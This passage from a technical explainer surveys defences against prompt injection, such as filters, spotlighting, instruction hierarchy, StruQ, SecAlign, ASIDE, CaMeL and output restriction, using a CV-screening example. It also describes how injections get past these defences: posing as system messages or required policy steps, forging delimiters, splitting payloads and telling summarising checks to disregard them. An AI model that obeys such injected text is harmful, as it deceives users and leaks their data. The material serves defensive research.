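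| None | 81.4 | 42.5 | 100 |
| PromptGuard | 71.1 | 35.7 | 94 |
| PromptArmor | 72.2 | 2.5 | 93 |
| DataFilter | 79.4 | 1.2 | 83 |

PromptArmor is a published defence that shares its name with the security company that tested Claude Cowork. It asks a large model (GPT-4.1 in this test) to identify the injection, then deletes the matching text. It performed nearly as well as DataFilter against the fixed attacks, but offered almost no more protection than PromptGuard against the adaptive attack.

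The injections that got past DataFilter often looked like a necessary step of the user's task. A filter that keeps harmless instructions because the task needs them will also keep an attack that seems to be needed. Deleting more would stop some of these attacks but also remove more legitimate text.

Datta and colleagues argue that filters built on generative models inherit the weaknesses of the model they protect. They report that an adaptive attack defeated one such detector, DataSentinel, every time. Their method uses a model that cannot carry out commands, but an attacker can still search for wording that it scores as harmless.

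Wang and colleagues call the strong attack an unrealistic worst case because it assumes that the attacker knows the system and its defences. A job applicant who has one try and cannot see the score is in a position much closer to that of an attacker using the fixed attacks. But anyone can download DataFilter, so an applicant who guesses that an employer uses it can test attacks on a copy before sending the CV.

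## Marking documents as data and training models to respect the mark

An application can also leave a document's text in place, mark it as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked part. The tags around Maria Lindqvist's CV are a simple example. A developer can describe the mark in the prompt, but the model may not respect it. Companies that make models can train them to respect it.

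### Three ways to mark one line

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, use the name spotlighting for three ways of marking a document in the prompt. Applied to the last line of Lindqvist's CV, they look like this:

```
Original       BSc Statistics, 2021
Delimiting     <<BSc Statistics, 2021>>
Datamarking    BSc^Statistics,^2021
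Encoding       QlNjIFN0YXRpc3RpY3MsIDIwMjE=
```

Delimiting puts a marker only at the start and end of the document. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the text in base64, a standard code of letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model has to decode it as it reads. In each case, the system prompt describes the mark and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text.

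Microsoft researchers tested spotlighting on OpenAI models from 2023 with 1,000 artificial documents. Each document contained a command for the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, about 60% of the attacks succeeded, and a warning in the prompt made little difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against datamarking and 1.8% against encoding.

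Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them badly because the model made decoding mistakes. Only GPT-4 performed well with encoded text.

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the delimiters can copy them. Simple versions of datamarking and encoding also have gaps. If datamarking only replaces spaces, an attack written without spaces carries no marks, so the researchers suggest inserting a random marker at random positions. A simple letter-substitution cipher is a poor encoding because an attacker can write gibberish that the application turns into a readable command. This would be much harder with base64.

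The researchers admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google later tried a version for emails that inserts a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this version worked mainly by breaking the attack's trigger phrases into unusual tokens, and that it would probably work poorly in some languages. On that account, the markers made familiar attack phrases harder to recognise but did not teach the model that marked text comes from an untrusted source.

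Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Using separate frequencies for the tones prevented accidental interference, but people still made free calls by imitating the tones. The lasting fix was a separate channel for control signals, but the researchers saw no straightforward way to give current language models one.

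### Ranking the sources of instructions

The instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank the sources of its input. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares language models to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. It proposes that a model should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The system message ranks highest, then the user's message, then the output of tools, which is where outside documents often arrive. OpenAI first trained GPT-3.5 this way, on artificial examples of conflicts between the levels.

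*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini, which reportedly had this training, with the task in the user's message and the document returned as the output of a dummy tool. An attack that told the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in 1% of cases. In Rashidi's trials on the same model, where the whole filled template went into one user message, a bare instruction in the document succeeded in 88% of cases. The tasks and attacks differed, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap. But the hierarchy can only rank a document below the task if the two arrive under different labels.

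In the CV application, the job description and the CV are in the same user message, so an instruction hierarchy based on message type can't rank one above the other. The developer could fix this by passing the CV to the model as the result of a tool call. However, the hierarchy would still apply only when instructions conflict. If the CV told scorers to count each year of SQL twice, the model might treat that line as a clarification of the task.

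Ranking also makes correct labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn the ranking even from training data not designed to teach it, because the assistant nearly always obeys the system prompt in recorded conversations. The model gives more influence to text with a privileged label, so an attacker who can forge that label gains more from a model that has learned the ranking well.

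Later work has added levels to the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes five levels and gives more weight in training to violations near the top.

### StruQ: reserved markers and ignored instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model should accept the instruction and the data as two separate inputs, as a database does with a parameterised query. The system combines ordinary software that assembles the prompt with a model trained on the resulting format.

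The software marks the instruction, the data and the start of the reply with reserved tokens, then deletes any text in the data that could produce those tokens. It has to repeat the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can create another. The closing tag of the CV application shows why:

```
Text in the CV       </c</cv>v>
After one pass       </cv>
After two passes     (nothing)
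```

The filter also deletes every pair of hash signs, because the researchers found that attackers could use them as a fairly effective substitute for a real marker. A Markdown document with second-level headings would therefore lose some of its formatting.

The training data come from an ordinary set of tasks with correct answers. The researchers leave half of the examples unchanged so that the model remains useful. In a quarter, they append the instruction from another, randomly chosen task to the data. In the last quarter, they also insert a fake reply to the first task before the appended instruction, with made-up markers around both, so that the first task seems finished. Examples without a data part remain unchanged. The correct answer is always the one to the original task.

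A training example for the CV application might add "Name the capital of Peru" to the end of a CV. The target output would still be a score and a sentence giving the reason. The added instruction doesn't need to be malicious, because any misplaced instruction can be used to train the model not to follow instructions in documents.

StruQ tested its defense on two open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with attacks that tried to make them print a specific word. The best handwritten attack succeeded 96% of the time on the unprotected models, but none succeeded more than 2% of the time on the protected ones. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

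Automated attacks did better. One attack, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrote the injection, succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Another, called GCG, succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral. It uses the target model's internal calculations to pick replacement tokens that make the attacker's answer more likely. GCG needs a copy of the model, and it usually produces gibberish that a recruiter would notice unless the applicant hid it.

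### SecAlign: learning which answer to avoid

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this leaves the probability of the wrong one largely unchanged, since a model can produce an enormous number of different replies. They therefore train on pairs of answers. Each example has a prompt containing an injection, a good answer that does the original task, and a bad answer that obeys the injection. In the CV example, the good answer is the score and the bad answer is "Lima". The bad answer does not have to be written specially, because it is the correct answer to the task that supplied the injected instruction.

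SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model to prefer one answer to another:

```
G = log( π(good | x) / π₀(good | x) )
B = log( π(bad | x)  / π₀(bad | x) )

loss = −log σ( β × (G − B) )
```

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. *G* and *B* measure how much more or less likely each answer has become. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between *G* and *B*. The comparison with the frozen copy discourages large changes to the model. A simpler loss that only subtracts one log-probability from the other, without this comparison, tends to produce incoherent text.

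At the start the two models are identical, so *G* and *B* are both zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the bad answer by 20 and leaves that of the good answer unchanged, β × (*G* − *B*) is 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. StruQ's loss, −log π(good | *x*), would not change.

The two methods differ most against automated attacks. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of three such attacks, in per cent:

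| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97 | 45 | 8 |

The training changed fewer than 0.5% of the weights, ran on four graphics processors and did not lower the quality of ordinary answers. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues used an improved version of this defence to build Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter open model. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) then presented attacks on StruQ and SecAlign that exploit knowledge of the models' architecture.

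Neither method teaches a model to handle misleading content. SecAlign trains a model to avoid answers that carry out a second task found in the data, but a false claim in a CV contains no such task. Both methods also train the model to ignore every instruction in the data, including ones the user wants it to follow. A user who wants an assistant to follow a file of reusable instructions would have to put that file in the instruction part, where the training offers no protection.

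### Separate vectors for instructions and data

In StruQ and SecAlign, a word in the CV still enters the model as the same vector as that word in the template. The model has to work out from the surrounding markers which of the two it is reading. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the vector itself. Software that knows where each token came from leaves the instruction tokens alone and rotates the vectors of the data tokens by 90 degrees. The rotation takes the numbers in a vector two at a time:

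```
instruction token:   (a, b)
data token:          (−b, a)

example:             (3, 1)  becomes  (−1, 3)
```

The rotation turns each data token's vector by 90 degrees without changing its length. Whether a token is rotated depends on its slot in the template, not on its characters, and the rotation needs no extra parameters. An earlier design, ISE, instead added a learned vector to each data token.

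The researchers then trained six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, without a single attack among the examples. They compared ASIDE with the same models trained on prompts that had special markers and a sentence explaining which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation score on the SEP dataset by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, while ISE brought no consistent gain. On four sets of indirect injections, the average attack success rates in per cent were:

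| Test set | Markers and explanation | ASIDE |
|---|---:|---:|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, attacks of a familiar type | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, attacks of an unfamiliar type | 45 | 36 |

The averages combine very different results across models. On the familiar StruQ attacks, Qwen3 8B's rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, although its original rate varied widely between runs. Llama 2 7B's rate barely changed on these attacks, and the model did slightly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

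One experiment isolated the effect of the rotation by giving only the injected words in a trained ASIDE model the unrotated vectors used for instructions. The model then carried out the injection almost twice as often, though the text was the same. A simple classifier could also tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly in ASIDE from the first layer on. With ISE, it could do so in the early layers, but the difference faded in later ones.

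Yet a model with perfect information about the source of every token still followed more than a quarter of the familiar StruQ attacks, which ASIDE's training had not directly taught it to decline. Combining the rotation with training like SecAlign's is an obvious next step. The researchers say their method is compatible with safety training, but they used none so that they could measure the effect of the rotation by itself.

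### Learned delimiters

*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that trains only the delimiters. The method adds four tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start and end of the instruction and the start and end of the data. Training adjusts the vectors for these four tokens and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The training resembles a mixture of StruQ and SecAlign. The good answer is the unprotected model's output when the document is clean, and the bad answer is its output when the document contains an attack. One part of the loss raises the probability of the good answer, and a second part, with less weight, raises that probability relative to the bad answer's.

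Without the learned delimiters, handwritten attacks from a common test set succeeded in 55% to 94% of cases on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With them, none succeeded. On the SEP dataset, the delimiters cut the success rate from 74–87% to about 2%. On CyberSecEval2, attacks still succeeded in 1.8% to 12.7% of cases. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved slightly in most tests.

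Placing all four tokens at the boundaries instead of at the beginning of the prompt, with the same loss, reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 from 23.08% to 0.48%.

Zhao and colleagues also describe an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the delimiters and surrounds the injection with forged copies. They tested five patterns, and the highest success rate on any model was 0.48%, but the training data included the same five patterns. The test therefore shows that delimiters can be trained to withstand known forgeries, but it gives little evidence of whether they would withstand new ones. Similarly, in 2024 Hines and colleagues cut the attack success rate below 5% by adding sample attacks to the prompt, but they distrusted the result because the samples resembled the test attacks.

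### When the attacker moves second

Most of the low rates above come from attacks that existed before the defence did. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead designed or tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

The defences fall into four groups. Three rely on prompts: spotlighting, repeating the user's request after the document (prompt sandwiching), and RPO, which searches for a protective prompt. Three rely on training: StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers. Four are detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, DataSentinel and MELON, use a hidden test to check whether a document has changed the model's behaviour. RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against users who ask for harmful content, while the other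 ten guard against prompt injection.

All the attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works on the defended system, keeps the promising ones and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways:

- A gradient method, GCG, chose replacement tokens using the target's internal calculations. The researchers found this approach unreliable and used it only on RPO.
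- A reinforcement learning method trained the attacking model itself. It had five rounds to improve each text, in 32 separate sessions per case, and the successful sessions changed its weights.
- A search method asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, showed it how the target had responded, and kept a varied pool of the best texts. It could query the target up to 800 times.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

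The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, often by posing as a system message. One successful text described the attacker's word as required by the software reading the answer, and contained no reserved markers for StruQ's filter to remove. The same method had success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Against DataSentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

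The search method attacked the other eight defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the search, in per cent. Meta SecAlign is a model, so it has a column of its own:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
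| Prompt sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

Meta SecAlign was trained from Llama-3.3-70B, so the last two columns show the effect of that training. The fixed attack's success rate fell from 35% to 5%, but the search still succeeded in 96% of cases. Of the added defenses, PIGuard gave most models the most resistance, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

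GPT-5 Mini held up best. The researchers believe that a larger budget would break it too, but they did not show this. They also say that prompt-based defences add no robustness, but this fits GPT-5 Mini less well than the other models, since spotlighting lowered the search's success from 75% to 47%. Part of that drop may be luck, because results vary a good deal between runs of the search. The spotlighting they describe uses delimiters, a form that Hines and colleagues advise against, so the test does not show how well random datamarking or encoding would work.

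### What people found that the search missed

On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both groups attacked, the human contestants together succeeded on all 29 and the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each challenge separately while the search had one run.

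Most individual submissions failed. On GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did, but repeated attempts still broke the defense.

Many of the successful texts disguised the attacker's action as a step that company policy required before the user's request could go ahead. Repeating the user's request after the document does not help against this, because the injected step is presented as part of fulfilling that request. MELON runs the model a second time with a request to summarise the tool output. To get past it, the search produced texts with a note that any system making a summary should disregard the injected instruction.

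### The value of making attacks more expensive

Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure how hard each defence was to break. They assume an attacker who has ample computing power and knows how the system works, as is usual in security research. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day offers no real security.

People who build defences can reply that few attackers are in this position. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave their test attackers complete access to the model, but note that real attackers typically lack it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree about detectors, which they call limited but useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

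Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how much effort the defences add for an attacker. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 on Llama-3.3-70B and 37 on Meta SecAlign. For GPT-5 Mini it was 58 with no added defence and 110 with MELON. These increases will barely slow an automated attacker who can query the system freely. For a job applicant with a single try, the fixed attack is the better guide, and training cut its success rate to a seventh of what it was.

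This protection weakens if one person can search on behalf of many others. NeuralExec, one of the automated attacks in the SecAlign tests, looks for a single wrapper that works on a given model with many tasks and injected instructions. If someone found such a wrapper for a model that employers use and put it into a CV template, every applicant who used the template would benefit from the search. SecAlign held up against NeuralExec in its own tests, but Nasr and colleagues' results show that a stronger search can find attacks that an earlier one missed.

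Some later defences have been tested against adaptive attacks, but the tests varied widely in strength. DataFilter stopped few of the attacks found by a strong search, and Zhan and colleagues largely overcame the splitting of forged markers by searching for substitute spellings. The learned delimiters were tested only against the forgeries in their own training data. None of these results shows a defence withstanding a search as thorough as the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

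### What a developer can apply

A developer who uses a closed model through an API can change the prompt but not the tokens, the vectors or the weights. The person who runs an open model has almost as many options as its maker:

| Measure | Closed model through an API | Open model on one's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Datamarking or encoding | Yes | Yes |
| Document in a separate message or tool result | Yes, if the API offers it | Yes |
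| Keeping reserved tokens out of the document | Can only filter the text | Yes |
| Training like StruQ or SecAlign | Only the maker | Yes |
| Rotated vectors | Only the maker | Yes, with further training |
| Learned delimiters | Only the maker | Yes, without changing the weights |

For the CV application on a closed model, the most promising change is to keep the scoring rules in the system prompt and the job description in the user message, and pass the CV as a tool result. This comes at no extra cost and lets the model apply any training it has had in treating tool results as data rather than instructions. Random datamarking is also easy to add, though the developer should rescore a batch of old CVs to check that the marks do not change the results.

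The choice of model probably matters more than either measure. With no added defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 30% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in none on GPT-5 Mini. No prompt-based defence in that comparison brought the attack's success rate on Gemini below 21%. These models date from 2025, and a provider may change its training without describing it, so developers have to repeat the comparison on current models with their own templates. The test should include attacks rewritten in response to the model's answers, because Meta SecAlign would have looked nearly safe if tested only against old attacks.

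## Splitting documents and separating reading from acting

Sanitising and marking are meant to stop a model from following a malicious document. Splitting assumes that the model may follow it anyway and limits the damage. The term covers four measures:

| Measure | What the developer separates | What a malicious document can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Parts of one document | The result for its chunk, and anything built from that result |
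| One call per document | Documents from each other | The result for that document |
| Separate reader and actor | Reading from acting | The text that the reader returns |
| Restricted output | The reply from free text | The choice among the allowed values |

### Cutting a document into chunks

Developers usually cut a document into chunks because it is too long for one prompt. The application summarises each chunk in a separate call, and a final call merges the summaries. Some filters also work chunk by chunk.

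As a defence, chunking would have to break up the attacker's instruction, which it seldom does. Suppose an application cuts a report every 1,000 tokens, and the report contains a 30-token instruction at a random position. A cut breaks the instruction only if it falls in one of the 29 gaps between its tokens:

```
P(cut inside the instruction) = 29 / 1,000 ≈ 3%
```

In the other 97% of cases, one chunk contains the whole instruction. If neighbouring chunks overlap by 30 tokens or more, which helps keep sentences intact, at least one chunk always contains the whole instruction.

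Merging can then carry the attack into the final summary. *sui-1* (2026) describes a system that summarises long documents by producing partial summaries of 300 to 600 words and merging them with a prompt to remove repetition but preserve all unique information. A false claim planted on a single page is unique information, so a model that follows this prompt correctly will keep it. A partial summary can also contain an instruction. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) warned that when developers feed one model's output into another prompt, an injection can be passed along with it, unchanged or modified.

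A model can also reassemble an instruction that arrives in pieces. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls this payload splitting and gives the example of a screening agent that summarises CVs containing scattered fragments of an instruction. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, found that fragments in separate tool outputs still produced the attacker's action in an average of 41% to 48% of cases across seven models, though never on GPT-5.6-Luna.

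Chunking also removes context that the model may need. A paper on prompt injection might introduce an example on one page and print it on the next, so a model that receives only the second page gets the command without the text that identifies it as an example. If a cut separated Maria Lindqvist's job title and dates from the description below them, the model could not tell how long she had written SQL reports. A two-page CV fits easily into one prompt, so the CV application does not need to split it.

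### One call per document

A recruiter with 100 CVs could put them all into one prompt and ask for a ranking. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this design highly vulnerable. A CV can contain an instruction to rank its author first, or to ignore everyone who worked for a particular company.

If Lindqvist's CV contained the second instruction and the model followed it, her file could lower the scores of up to 99 other applicants. If the application instead makes a separate call for each CV and records one score per call, her instruction can change only her own score, because the call that includes her CV contains no others.

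Other applicants can still lose out, because the employer ranks the scores. If there are five interviews, an applicant with an undeserved 10 may displace the one who would have come fifth. But a manipulated CV that is scored separately can displace at most one person from the shortlist, while in a shared prompt it could displace everyone except its author.

Separate calls use only about 2% to 3% more tokens in this case, because repeating a template of about 100 tokens for each of 100 CVs adds 9,900 tokens to the 300,000 to 600,000 in the CVs. Accuracy may also improve, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a model to struggle with more than a few dozen CVs at once.

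Splitting the documents prevents direct comparison, because a model that sees one CV at a time cannot decide between two applicants who both deserve a 7. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes several compromises: pointwise ranking scores one document at a time, pairwise ranking compares two, setwise ranking repeatedly picks the best of a group, and listwise ranking orders a whole list. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) shows how an instruction inside one document can hijack the comparison in every method except pointwise ranking, which makes no comparison.

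Ranking 100 CVs by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, and each CV appears in 99 of them. A CV with a working injection could win all 99 but could not affect the 4,851 comparisons between other applicants. A developer could limit the injection's effect further by scoring every CV separately and comparing only those with equal scores near the cut-off.

Separate calls protect the other applicants only if the calls share nothing that a CV can influence. If the application keeps one chat history for all CVs, or lets the model save notes between them, an instruction in one CV can affect how the model assesses later ones. The protection can also be lost if a later step combines the documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which a search selects the CVs most similar to the job requirements, without a language model reading them. An applicant can get selected by imitating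 the public job advertisement. If a model then summarises the selected CVs in one prompt, an instruction in one of them can affect what the summary says about the rest.

### Restricting what the reader can return

A model that reads a single CV can still return any text unless the application restricts its output. The number of possible replies sets a limit on how much information a reply can carry. With *N* possible replies, the limit is log₂ *N* bits:

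```
whole number from 1 to 10:       log₂ 10       ≈     3.3 bits
200 free printable characters:   200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314   bits
```

The 95 characters are the printable ones in ASCII. In the CV application, the model's output is a score and a sentence giving the reason, so nearly all of the capacity is in the sentence. That sentence could contain a new instruction, a link to an outside image or part of the developer's prompt. If ordinary software accepts only a whole number from 1 to 10, an attacker who fully controls the model can still get only ten possible outputs through.

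One of those outputs is a 10, which is what a dishonest applicant wants. Restricting the output limits what a steered model can affect, but it does not ensure that the answer is correct.

Small outputs can also add up. The scores of 100 CVs can carry 332 bits, about as much as 50 freely chosen characters. A single applicant who never sees a score cannot use this, but an attacker who can submit many CVs and see every score could. If the reader's prompt contains a password of 12 random printable characters, or about 79 bits, 24 scores have enough capacity to reveal it. Secrets therefore do not belong in the reader's prompt, even if each answer is short.

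In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested restricted output in three agents, which are systems that use language models to take actions with tools. In each agent, one model reads the untrusted text and another chooses the actions. The reading model may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The researchers also limit how many values it can pass on at once, so that an attacker cannot encode a message in a long series.

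The shopping agent's reader gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The acting model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the reader turns a stranger's emails into a choice of predefined time slots. In the bug-fixing agent, it turns a bug report into a category and the numbers of suspicious files and lines. The table shows percentages without and then with the restriction:

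| Agent | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 → 22.4 | 31.7 → 0 |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0 → 91.0 | 63.0 → 0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 → 45.0 | 98.9 → 0 |

The zeros follow from the design. For example, the attack on the bug-fixing agent asked for an unrelated file, and no combination of the permitted values can express that request. However, Jacob and colleagues don't count false information as an attack. A malicious bug report could still send the acting model to the wrong file.

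The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes because the wording of a bug report often helps explain the bug. Choosing the permitted fields also took considerable testing. The shopping and calendar agents lost nothing because a few numbers or time slots contain most of what the acting model needs.

The median further protects the shopping agent, because one manipulated review among many can shift it only slightly. An employer has just one CV from each applicant, so taking a median would not help.

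For the CV application, the developer could replace the free sentence with a choice from a fixed list, such as "too little experience" or "strong match". A choice among eight reasons would add only 3 bits. Alternatively, the reader could return facts, such as years of Python, years of SQL and whether the applicant has used cloud storage, and ordinary software could calculate the score using the employer's rules. The reader would then have no field in which to pass on a request for full marks. It could still report five years of Python when the CV lists two, but a recruiter can check that number much more easily than an unexplained score of 8.

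### A reader that cannot act

Suppose the employer now wants an assistant that can also search files and invite applicants by email. A steered model could then do more than return a wrong score. Willison's 2023 proposal separates the model that reads from the model that acts. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

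1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model writes a summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2.
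5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

The privileged model sees the names $VAR1 and $VAR2 but never the text they stand for. An instruction in an email to delete all messages can therefore influence only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything. Willison's one exception is that the controller may pass the privileged model a result that the controller can check against a fixed set of categories.

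The attacker can still influence the summary, which a person will read. Willison describes a summary that offers the user a funny picture in return for pasting a block of coded text, containing their private data, into a website. He also wants the controller to block links and images from unapproved sites, since either could leak data. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model will treat it as the user's own.

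Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model could undo the protection.

### Six patterns with one rule

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list six designs, including the dual-model pattern. In all six, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

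| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | The content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Isolated calls each read one document, and a separate step combines their restricted results | The result for the attacker's own document |
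| Dual model | A model without tools reads, and a model with tools handles only names for the results | The text behind a name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted text is read, and the program calls isolated readers | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Whatever the model derived from the request |

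Context minimisation mainly defends against malicious users. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the request, so the instruction is gone when the model writes the quote.

Map-reduce takes its name from a method of spreading calculations over many computers. For CV screening, it works like this:

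1. A model that sees the job requirements but no CVs writes the ranking criteria.
2. In the map step, an isolated call for each CV fills in fixed fields or gives scores for those criteria.
3. In the reduce step, ordinary software combines the results and returns the best candidates.

The reduce step can use a language model instead, even one with tools, but software must first check that every result has the permitted form.

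A recruiter may also want to know why one candidate came first. To avoid giving the raw CVs to the model that explains the ranking, the researchers have a privileged model write a sentence with gaps, such as "candidate X is the best because they have Y more years of experience", and a program to fill them. The program calculates Y by subtracting the years of experience that isolated readers extracted for each candidate. Applicants can't change the wording of the sentence this way, although they can still inflate their own number.

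Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten worked designs. These show which parts of a system an instruction can and cannot reach, but they do not measure how well the finished applications would perform. The researchers recommend combining patterns, since one alone is unlikely to be enough.

### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern stops an attacker from choosing the assistant's action, but the attacker can still change its details. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's email address is in the meeting notes, which also contain an instruction planted by an attacker. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model reads the notes and returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

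Google DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. At this point it has seen only the request.
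2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model and requires a particular type of answer, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another keeps the record of its origin.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

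For the recruitment assistant, the program might look like this:

```
cv      = open_file("lindqvist.pdf")
address = ask_reader("Find the applicant's email address", cv)
send_email(to = address, text = INVITATION)
```

An instruction in the CV can change the address but cannot add a fourth line to the program. The interpreter also tracks that the address came from the CV. A policy could allow the email only if the address matches the one the applicant confirmed when registering, and otherwise refer the decision to the recruiter.

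CaMeL protects both control flow and data flow. Control flow is the order of the steps and the conditions under which they run. CaMeL fixes it before any untrusted text enters, so a document cannot add a step. Data flow is the movement of values between steps, and its protection depends on the policies. If the policy allows email to any address, it also allows email to the attacker's address.

Neither protection ensures that a score is correct. If an instruction in Lindqvist's CV produces a 10, the score still passes from the CV to the recruiter, as the program specifies. For the original CV application, which has no tools, CaMeL would therefore add little protection beyond what separate calls and restricted output already provide.

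The DeepMind researchers write that prompt injection is not fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and too many requests for approval wear users down. They also note that the quarantined model can be a small one on the user's own computer, which helps privacy because the company that runs the privileged model never sees the documents.

### What CaMeL costs

In a passage that Willison quotes, the DeepMind researchers say CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo with strong guarantees. Other groups have since found CaMeL less useful. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports that it completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, ranging from 25% to 75% across the four task groups. In *AgentSys* (2026), no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 30.0% of ordinary tasks. Such a large difference on the same benchmark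 suggests that the result depends heavily on the model and set-up.

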